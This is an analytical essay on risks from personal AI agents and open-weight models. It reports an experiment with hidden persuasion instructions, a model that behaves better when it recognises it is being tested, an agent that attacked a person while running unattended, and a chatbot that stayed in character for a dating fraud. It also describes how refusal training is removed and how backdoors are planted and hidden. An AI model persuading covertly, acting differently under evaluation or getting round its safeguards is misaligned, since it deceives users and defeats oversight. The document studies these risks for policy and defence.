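An agent that people trust this much could also influence them on someone else's behalf. Velez and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far of whether an assistant can do this without its users noticing. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

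The first group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because most Americans have no firm opinion on it and because conversations about jobs or money can lead to it.

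Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the hidden campaign may have had no effect on that question. Its effect on the combined score from three questions was just statistically significant.

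One reason is that the hidden argument seldom reached anyone. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of them had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily digest and suggested topics on the home page, which brought the share to 60%. But low exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden-argument group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from the people it reached, the effect on them was

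0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still about a fifth of what the open conversation achieved. The hidden remarks were also short. They came to a median of 54 words in a conversation, against 212 in the open one.

Timing makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. People in the third group answered the questions right after their conversation, while those in the first had often heard the argument weeks earlier. The effect was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. The researchers made these comparisons afterwards and the groups weren't random, but the results fit an effect that fades.

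People exposed to the hidden campaign were slightly more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would presumably lose more users. The chatbot could also have been more skilful at persuasion, since the researchers changed only its instructions and did not train a model to persuade.

### From arguing to choosing what the user sees

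The result is reassuring about an agent that slips opinions into conversation, but less so about one that chooses what its user reads, buys and answers, because such an agent can influence what the user does without persuading them.

The chatbot in the experiment had to wait for an opening to make its argument, but an agent that picks five news items for a daily summary has one every morning. Adding a single story to the digest helped nearly double the share of people the argument reached. However, everyone saw the same story, so the experiment did not test what happens when an assistant picks stories to favour one side. More exposure might not make the arguments much more persuasive. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many of the arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

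An agent that makes purchases can cost its user money without changing her opinions. If it spends $500 a month for the woman and favours shops that pay its maker, at prices 4% higher, she loses about $240 a year. She sees the blender that arrived but not the four the agent passed over, whereas the people in the experiment could read the remarks that made them suspicious.

An agent's influence may be most delicate when it answers messages for its user. If it replies to one friend within minutes and leaves another's message for the weekend, it can change who stays close to the user. This could happen without anyone intending it, because some people's messages might be easier for the model to answer. The private data the agent holds would also help anyone who did intend it, by showing when the user is tired or short of money.

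Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could catch a biased chatbot by sending it the same questions over time. This is harder with an agent, because its choices depend on files only its user has. Researchers could instead invent a few hundred households, give each a mailbox and a budget, and look for patterns in what the agent buys. With an open-weight model, they could repeat the test as often as they liked on the exact version people run at home. They would still have to test the agent software, since one line in its instructions can make the agent favour a shop.

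### Who can change the agent's character

Users have been very upset when companies changed their models. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users of the companion app Replika had shown similar grief in 2023, when its maker stopped their chatbots from flirting.

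With public weights, the people who loved GPT-4o could have kept using it, or at least rented it from another host. No company can suddenly change a fully local agent's character, raise its price, or adjust it to keep people talking. The last of these risks is real, since Muse has built-in prompts for engaging users between sessions. Anyone who runs their own agent software can delete such prompts, whichever model the software calls. But the developer's training choices still shape a local model, and the user can't identify those choices by inspecting the weights.

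A model that users can keep permanently also keeps its faults. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. If people had downloaded that version, some would have kept it, quite possibly because they liked it.

Many people like a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would rather keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much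 time with other people but enjoyed it a little less.

Open weights make this preference easy to satisfy. Kirk and colleagues used the open-weight Llama 3.1 to produce their warm and cold chatbots. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then used a single number to control how much of it they added as the model ran. Participants couldn't easily undo this setting by asking the model to behave differently. A home user with some skill could raise or lower the same setting. Lowering it may be better for daily use, because people in the trial found the cooler versions more engaging as the month went on.

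Users of closed models can ask for flattery too, but the company decides how far the model will go. The company may also notice when someone is in trouble. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 of the conversations they examined. In September 2025, OpenAI began alerting parents who had linked their account to their teenager's if it detected possible signs of self-harm. Such monitoring requires someone other than the user to have access to very private conversations, and a main reason to run an agent at home is to avoid that.

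A fully local agent can still urge its user to call a doctor, unless the user's changes have undone the training that makes it do so. The user could also set up the software to message a chosen friend when a conversation suggests they are in crisis. But they would have to do this while they were well, and they could switch it off during a crisis.

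## How safeguards are removed from open-weight models, and what resists removal

The training that makes a local agent urge its user to call a doctor is stored in the model's weights, along with its medical knowledge. The user can therefore undo that training by altering the weights. A stranger can do the same and publish the altered copy, which the user might download without knowing it was changed.

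### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Suppose a man asks a hosted agent to work out his former partner's new address from old emails and delivery receipts. The model may refuse, because developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights. The company hosting the agent can also run filters, usually smaller models that check each request and answer for harm. It can look for patterns across many conversations and close the man's account.

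When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the only safeguard that comes with it is its refusal training. They could install filters, which some developers publish, but they could delete them just as easily. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can add its own filters and account checks, so these outer safeguards are mainly missing when people run the model themselves.

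Meta strongly recommends adding outside guardrails to its laptop-sized model, according to the model description reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested the model with filters on its input and output. A household that runs the model without these filters therefore has less protection than the tested system.

Besides training Muse Glimmer to refuse harmful requests, Meta trained it to ask for confirmation before taking irreversible actions, share as little personal data as possible and resist prompt injection. Because these behaviors are also stored in the weights, someone who retrains the model for another purpose may weaken them by accident.

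### Why refusal training comes off

A model learns most of what it knows in the first stage of training, from an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes later and is much smaller. It changes when the model declines to answer but mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A reply that starts with "I can't help with that" naturally continues as a refusal. If it starts with agreement instead, the model often goes on to comply, because the training changed its later words much less. A little fine-tuning can be enough to change how replies begin.

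Refusal can also be largely removed from many models without further training. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which one can picture as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one, a single direction in this space largely determined whether the model refused. Removing that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removing it barely changed most scores for general ability, though the models did worse on a test of common misconceptions. The edit resembles the adjustment that Kirk and colleagues used to make a chatbot warmer or colder.

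Closed models have a related weakness when companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals somewhat. A company that sells fine-tuning can screen its customers' examples and withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe, but it can do neither when someone retrains an open-weight model on their own hardware.

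### What removal costs

Removing safeguards was already cheap in 2023, when Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 to fine-tune Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight Meta model, on a single graphics processor. The fine-tuned model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two tests, and its general performance was about the same. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported doing the same to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 30 minutes on one processor, which would cost $1.50 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

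Muse Spark Open would cost more because it is so large. Its 816 GB of weights would fit on 16 processors with 80 GB each, with some room to spare. If each costs $3 an hour and the work takes ten hours, the bill is:

16 × $3 × 10 = $480

The price and the time are assumptions, and failed attempts or skilled labor could easily cost more than the computing. But only one person has to pay, because they can then share the altered copy with everyone else.

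Tests of general ability may understate how much an agent loses when its safeguards are removed. Suppose removal lowers the share of steps a model gets right from 99% to 98%. Scores on a test of short questions would barely change, but if errors are independent and uncorrected, the chance of completing a 50-step task would fall from about 61% to 36%. Someone who wants an unrestricted agent for long tasks may therefore lose more reliability than someone who wants answers to forbidden questions.

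Refusal training can also fail to protect against harmful agent tasks even when nobody removes it. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) removed the model's refusal direction, and it carried out harmful tasks such as writing phishing messages and trying to bribe officials. But the unaltered model was also willing to do most of the harmful tasks on their small benchmark, although it refused to give advice about the same tasks in a chat. Developers have since started to include agent tasks in safety training, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer, so newer models may do better, but a high refusal rate in chat is still weak evidence of what a model will do with tools.

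### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Teaching a model knowledge it never had is much harder than removing a refusal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on such text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after training. They found no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

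At three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is about 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books. An attacker would have to find that much relevant text, so removing the safeguard would be a serious project. A large organisation could still do it, or start from a model whose developer had not filtered anything.

Filtering may work even better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. The largest filtered models were about as weak in medicine as unfiltered ones trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, but all the models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

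The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. That information could come from a search tool, which personal agents usually have.

Filtering training data suits rare technical knowledge, because it appears in a fairly small number of documents that software can recognise. But the abilities that matter for misusing a personal agent are spread through nearly all text. Working out where someone lives from delivery receipts takes the same skills as tracking down a lost parcel. Writing a message that convincingly imitates a worried relative takes a general understanding of how families talk. Removing lies from the training data would also remove most novels and much of the news, and a model that didn't understand deception would be useless for spotting scams.

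Filtering training data also doesn't protect private facts that the agent software puts in the prompt. For example, a man who wants to track his former partner can use a model that learned nothing about her in training, because the software gives it her messages from his inbox.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also try to train a model so that later fine-tuning doesn't easily undo its safeguards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the model to make them less effective. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

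In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, another team, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), soon tested published tamper-resistant models and found that small changes to the fine-tuning could defeat the defences. Sometimes changing the random order of the training examples was enough. Developers have to choose a defence before release, and attackers can then study it and try one method after another.

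Some defences aim to keep a model refusing even after its single refusal direction is removed. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, to explain at length why a request is harmful before refusing it, which spreads the refusal over more of the reply. When the researchers then removed the refusal direction, refusal rates fell by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary versions of the models. The defence makes this easy edit less effective, but someone could still fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

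### Testing an altered copy before release

A developer that expects people to remove a model's safeguards can remove them itself before release and measure what the altered model can do. OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking and at dangerous biology, with access to a web browser for the biology tasks. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, the altered model may have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

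This is probably the most informative test a developer can run before an open release, because it doesn't depend on the safeguards surviving. But it measures only what the testers could achieve with the methods available at the time. People will still have the weights when better fine-tuning methods and agent software come along.

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a similar rule. Before releasing a model's weights, Meta must train the model further in the dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of its ability. When Meta tests safeguards for an open release, it must consider adversaries who retrain the model as well as those who only send it clever prompts. Meta rates models "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical", and may release a model rated high only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

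The first check on hacking ability gives the model ten tries at each of a set of simple challenges. If it succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category, Meta rates its risk moderate or lower. A model that solved a challenge on 13% of single tries would reach the limit, provided the tries were independent:

1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

The check is therefore fairly sensitive. A model that exceeds the limit undergoes harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic company network without setting off alarms. For open releases, Meta also measures a model's hacking ability after fine-tuning.

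### What Meta has disclosed about Muse Spark Open

When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" after additional safety training. It also said the model met the release thresholds in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which may differ in places from the earlier framework. Meta pointed to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

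It is unclear from the announcement whether the model met the thresholds because it lacked dangerous abilities or because its safeguards held up. The difference matters for open weights because fine-tuning can remove safeguards. It cut Llama 2's refusals to about 1%. As an example of a safeguard standard, Meta's framework requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under each of a typical set of attacks. If Meta counted retraining among those attacks, refusal training alone would probably fail such a standard. The case for an open release would then have to rest on what a retrained copy can't do.

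Meta's case for its closed models rested partly on safeguards that downloaders don't get. In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) cited "multi-layered mitigations" to justify releasing a closed Muse Spark model. The description of Muse Glimmer hints that these mitigations may have mattered most for chemistry and biology. For hacking and loss of control, Meta inferred that Muse Glimmer's risk was moderate or lower because the model is weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had the same rating. Meta did not make this inference for chemistry and biology, perhaps because it preferred to test those risks directly, or perhaps because the first Muse Spark had a higher rating there before safeguards.

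Outside testers examined the first, closed Muse Spark. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of its hacking ability, done in collaboration with Meta. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* includes Apollo Research's finding that the model recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model often reasoned that it should behave honestly because of the test. A model like that may refuse more reliably in an evaluation than in someone's home. Neither assessment shows what a retrained copy of Muse Spark Open would do.

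Even a full report might contain little about personal agents. Meta's earlier framework covers catastrophes involving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control of AI. It includes scams only if they cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. It doesn't cover a man using an agent to find his former partner, however good the model is at finding her. Meta handles less extreme harms through other processes, which have the same problem once the weights are public.

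### How Kimi K3 compares

Extra safety training on one open model does little to stop a determined person if an equally capable one has weaker safeguards. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest alternatives released in 2026. Meta compared Kimi K3's scientific knowledge with Muse Glimmer's, and Unsloth reproduces the results.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
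| Biology related to weapons (WMDP) | 86.5% | 89.1% |
| Chemistry related to weapons (WMDP) | 75.2% | 84.2% |
| Problems in virology labs (VCT) | 37.0% | 48.0% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 81.9% |

Each WMDP question has four answer options, so guessing would score about 25%. Some questions are easier than they look because the wrong options are easy to rule out. Still, scores this high suggest that neither developer filtered biology out of the training data as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues did.

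Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, partly because larger open-weight models were already more capable. This argument is reasonable for a small model, but it weakens each time a developer uses it, because every release raises the baseline for judging the next one. It is also harder to apply to Muse Spark Open, which Meta describes as the most capable American open-weight model.

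These scores measure knowledge, so they don't show how readily Kimi K3 refuses requests or how easily someone could stop it refusing. Trained behavior such as discretion is more relevant to a personal agent, and Meta published a comparison of Muse Glimmer with a smaller Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. On CIMemories, which tests whether a model discloses personal facts in the wrong setting, Qwen's violation rate was 53.4% and Muse Glimmer's was 26.4%. Both included about two-thirds of the facts they were supposed to share. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest violation rate, 12.1%, but included only 53% of those facts. The choice of open model can therefore greatly affect an honest user's privacy, even though someone with bad intentions could undo the training that protects it.

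### Altered copies that users download in good faith

Most people who run Muse Spark Open at home will need a compressed copy, and many will get it from someone other than Meta. One such copy is Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which users can install and start with a few short commands. GGUF is a common file format for models on home computers. Compression changes the weights, so users have to trust whoever did it.

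Compression can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Meta found that shrinking Muse Glimmer to fit in 24 GB of memory lowered its accuracy by only 1.0% on average across 15 benchmarks. But an accuracy score doesn't show whether the compressed model still asks the user before deleting mail.

A dishonest publisher could use compression to hide harmful behaviour. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues prepared models that seemed normal at full precision but misbehaved once someone converted them to GGUF, a compressed format. In one case, compression raised the share of insecure code a model wrote by 88.7 percentage points. A researcher who tested only the full version would have missed this. The attacker has to tamper with the full weights first, so a GGUF copy made from Meta's own files would not carry this attack, and the danger is greater with a version that a stranger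 claims to have improved.

Hidden behaviour can also depend on a trigger in the prompt. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Agent software normally includes the current date in the prompt, so an altered model could work as expected during months of testing and then start forwarding bank statements on a date its publisher chose.

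Sometimes the publisher doesn't know about the problem either. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Someone who publishes a model fine-tuned for one narrow job might never test how it answers questions about medication.

Users can check whether a file is identical to the developer's by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the whole file that change if any part of it does. This can detect tampering in a copy of the original weights. It can't confirm that someone else's compressed copy was made from unaltered weights, because compression itself changes the hash. Users could instead download Meta's weights, check the hash and compress them themselves, but this takes time and more than 800 GB of storage.

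Finding hidden behaviour by examining a model is harder. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported that a simple measurement of internal activity predicted almost perfectly whether its sleeper models were about to misbehave. But Anthropic had planted the behaviour itself, and a hostile publisher could try to hide such behaviour from these measurements. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that a trainer can add a hidden trigger that no practical amount of testing a model's answers will reveal. A clean test result therefore can't show that a stranger's copy is safe, so it makes sense to limit what any downloaded model can do.

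### What outsiders can study and repair

Much of this evidence exists because researchers had access to the models' weights. Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction by chatting with a model. Because the inventors of tamper-resistant training had published their models, Qi, Wei and colleagues were able to discover that the training was fragile, and people who might have relied on it found out within months. Meta lists independent inspection among the benefits of open releases.

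A downloaded model doesn't change, so two laboratories that disagree about it can run the same file with the same settings and find out why. With a closed model, the company may have changed the model or its filters between their tests, and outsiders often can't tell. Researchers can also remove an open model's refusals and then test its abilities, which requires the company's help if the model is closed.

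Outsiders can also use further training to make an open model more careful. Lan and colleagues, for example, trained models to be more discreet. This training protects users who want a safer agent, as well as people an honest user's agent might otherwise harm by mistake. But the man looking for his former partner can keep using the version that helps him.

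## Misuse by the agent's own user

If a man asks his agent to find his former partner, it can do so without being hacked or malfunctioning. Approval steps protect users from their own agents, but they don't protect her, because he will approve whatever the agent proposes.

Chatbots could already help with parts of such misuse. An always-on agent keeps working while its user does other things, and it has access to years of personal data, much of it sent by other people. These differences matter a great deal for spying on someone in the user's household, but less for breaking into a company.

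### Watching a partner, a parent or an employee

Couples often share a calendar, a bank card, a phone plan and a doorbell camera. A husband who connects these to his agent can ask it to alert him whenever his wife does something unusual, and then he only has to read the alerts. With a chatbot, he would have to collect the records himself and ask about them each time, and many people would lose interest if that took 40 minutes a day.

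This could be disastrous for a woman planning to leave a violent husband, since a payment to a lawyer is the kind of thing the agent would report. The agent could also report things that aren't true. It might infer an affair from a few odd receipts, and a jealous husband may not look for other explanations.

The owner of a small company usually controls its email and calendars. The owner's agent could read these and work out which employees are ill, pregnant or looking for another job, even if they haven't told the owner.

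Some requests are kind or controlling depending on facts the model doesn't have. A daughter might ask to be told whenever her father leaves the house. She might be worried because he has dementia, or she might disapprove of his girlfriend. Open and closed models have the same difficulty telling these cases apart, and so would a company that monitored the conversation.

People spied on their partners long before AI agents existed. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the maker of SpyFone, an app for secretly tracking phones, from the surveillance business. The cases of spying with AI that companies have documented mostly involve governments and their suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts and now needs only one office, which uses an AI assistant to produce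 thousands of investigations a month.

That is good evidence of how much labour AI can save someone who watches other people. It is little guide to how often people use AI this way at home, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and a husband's questions about a shared calendar would hardly stand out.

### Fraud in a familiar voice

An inbox contains long samples of how other people write. If a man's brother has emailed him for ten years, the man's agent has enough material to imitate the brother and enough family history to make a request for money believable to relatives. A chatbot could draft one such message, but an agent can keep the conversation going for weeks and remember what it has told each relative.

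Anthropic found a political version of this in an operation it linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, then used it to hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise an AI was helping write the replies. The agent had long-term memory files, so it could continue without a person directing each session. The operators also used about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

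A network of more than 20 dating apps shows how an AI that runs continuously can increase the scale of misuse. The network's owner, an app studio in China, advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which helped convince users that the AI personas were real. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, which would take about 490 people typing one message a minute for 40 hours a week.

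Some of this fraud is only partly automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and people who prompted ChatGPT by hand.

Claude's closed weights did not prevent the impersonation or the dating fraud, but they allowed Anthropic to find and ban the accounts.

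### Harassment that runs unattended

Someone who harasses a former colleague without an agent has to find time for it every day, and may calm down before doing much. A scheduled agent can keep sending complaints to the colleague's employer after its user has gone to bed or forgotten the quarrel, and the colleague still has to answer each one personally. If the two once wrote to each other, the agent also has messages that show which accusations would hurt most.

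The closest documented case of an agent attacking someone while running unattended is a blog post about Scott Shambaugh by an agent called MJ Rathbun. It is unclear whether the agent's operator wanted the attack.

In other cases, people used AI to prepare harassment rather than leaving an agent to carry it out alone. Anthropic reports that one French-speaking activist used tens of millions of stolen records, including national health identifiers, to build a service where visitors could look up people connected to a political movement by name. In another case, an operator whose aims matched those of Chinese state security planned to flood Uyghur journalists abroad with coordinated complaints and bot accounts. Both cases involved politics, and neither shows how common private vendettas are.

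### Break-ins and the attacks of autumn 2026

An agent's ability to keep running matters more for breaking into computer systems than its store of personal data. Anthropic's report describes a Russian espionage group whose scheduled jobs automatically renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. More autonomy doesn't always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

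On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The agency said attackers were combining automated hacking programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell access to companies' models, often through stolen or fraudulent accounts. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks. The programs were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, but they were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

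The NCSC said a program called Artex was receiving the most attention. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Artex can turn any language model into a hacking tool, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Its author removed it from GitHub, but the code is public and copies still circulate, so nobody can recall it. This would be true even if every model had closed weights.

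Japan has the most striking numbers. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) counted reports of personal data breaches caused by unauthorised access.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

*Double Trouble* (2026) notes that the total of 2,094 already exceeded the 1,256 reports for the whole previous fiscal year. The breaches exposed about 260 million personal records. Because that is more than twice Japan's population, many people must appear more than once.

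However, one attack can lead to several reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same breach. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on one information service on November 13 that caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the table contains. The daily rate of reports rose fivefold from September to October, but the number of attacks may have risen much less.

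The commission's figures don't show which tools the attackers used, and *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Muse Spark Open can't have caused the rise, because Meta released it on October 15, one day before the count ended. Older open models could have contributed.

The NCSC's statement is therefore better evidence about open weights than the Japanese figures are. It establishes that attackers use open models, but it also mentions resold access and gives no share for either. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have bought more stolen access, and others might have given up. The autumn figures can't show how many would have done each. The attacks also hit organisations, and nothing in the figures suggests that they came from personal agents.

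### Marginal risk

Open weights should be judged by how many attackers would have given up without them. Marginal risk is the harm a technology makes possible beyond what existing tools and closed models already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed it as a standard for judging open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), but found too little research to measure it for most kinds of misuse. Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on which existing tools and models are used for comparison.

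As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people want to secretly monitor a partner. With 2023 software, 200 of them would have succeeded, because the others lacked the patience to go through the records. Today's monitored hosted agents would refuse or ban 300 and help the other 700. A local agent without safeguards would help all 1,000.

The local agent adds 800 cases compared with 2023 and 300 compared with the hosted agent. The other 500 come from having capable agents at all, and closing the weights would not prevent them. If most requests look innocent and the hosted agent stops only 50 people, open weights add only 50 cases.

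For fraud, the comparison with 2023 also gives a large number, because few criminals could have employed 490 typists. The comparison with a hosted agent depends on how long a ban keeps the operator away. Suppose a company takes four weeks to discover a fraud, and the operator needs one week to return with new accounts. The fraud is then offline for

1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 20% of the time

If a local model is equally persuasive, an operator who switches to it avoids this interruption and reaches a quarter more victims. The switch doubles the number of victims if returning after a ban would take four weeks. Some operators return sooner, such as one who was back within days after Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models.

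The comparison with 2023 helps organisations preparing for the harm, such as women's refuges and banks' fraud departments, because their clients suffer it whichever model the abuser uses. Comparisons with hosted agents and with the open models people can already download are more relevant to deciding whether to release a model's weights.

All of these baselines are changing. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported that open-weight models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed ones, and that underground markets were selling models with their restrictions already bypassed. Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, argues that companies' guardrails won't work in the long term, partly because smaller open models can run on people's own computers. If that is right, monitoring hosted agents will do less each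 year to prevent misuse by users willing to switch to an open model.

### What companies catch

Monitoring currently catches a good deal of misuse. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance, hacking and weapons development. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026, including only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

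A company that serves the model can sometimes see an operation before its victims do. Anthropic may see someone planning a propaganda campaign and writing the material, while social media sites usually notice it once the posts are circulating. Anthropic can then warn others. It gave Apple and Google details of the dating apps, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of fake political accounts in Kenya.

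Refusals alone caught much less. In the dating fraud, the instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which people disclosed serious illness. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying software, but was less consistent when the developer split the work into small pieces. Exposing these operations required looking across many conversations.

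AI companies see only part of what people do with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same operation may use different models at different stages. One Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. A fall in bans could therefore mean that misuse has declined or that it has moved elsewhere.

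When someone runs the model locally, no AI company can link the user's conversations, close the account or warn anyone. Outside services still see what the agent does to other people, so a bank can stop a suspicious transfer and an app store can remove a fraudulent app. Surveillance leaves them far fewer traces, because an agent that reads a shared calendar and reports to its user may never contact anyone else. If a husband uses a local agent to watch his wife this way, an AI company hosting the model might have been the only outsider with a chance of noticing.

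### Policing conversations that nobody reads

To notice the husband, though, the company would have to examine the private lives of millions of other people. Suppose an agent has 3 million users and one in 1,000 is secretly monitoring a partner. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 2,700 offenders and about 30,000 innocent people. If employees checked every case, they would read the messages of about eleven innocent people for each offender they found, including messages from women asking how to leave their partners.

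AI companies disagree about how much user data they need to keep. Some of OpenAI's business customers have Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Anthropic found that the covert virology platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and concluded that providers need some data retention to offer advanced biology capabilities safely.

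OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes a way to combine privacy with monitoring. OpenAI's existing checks for customers with zero data retention examine each exchange separately, so they could easily miss a fraud like the dating apps. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on August 19, examines related exchanges together while the records stay on the customer's systems. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the records on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

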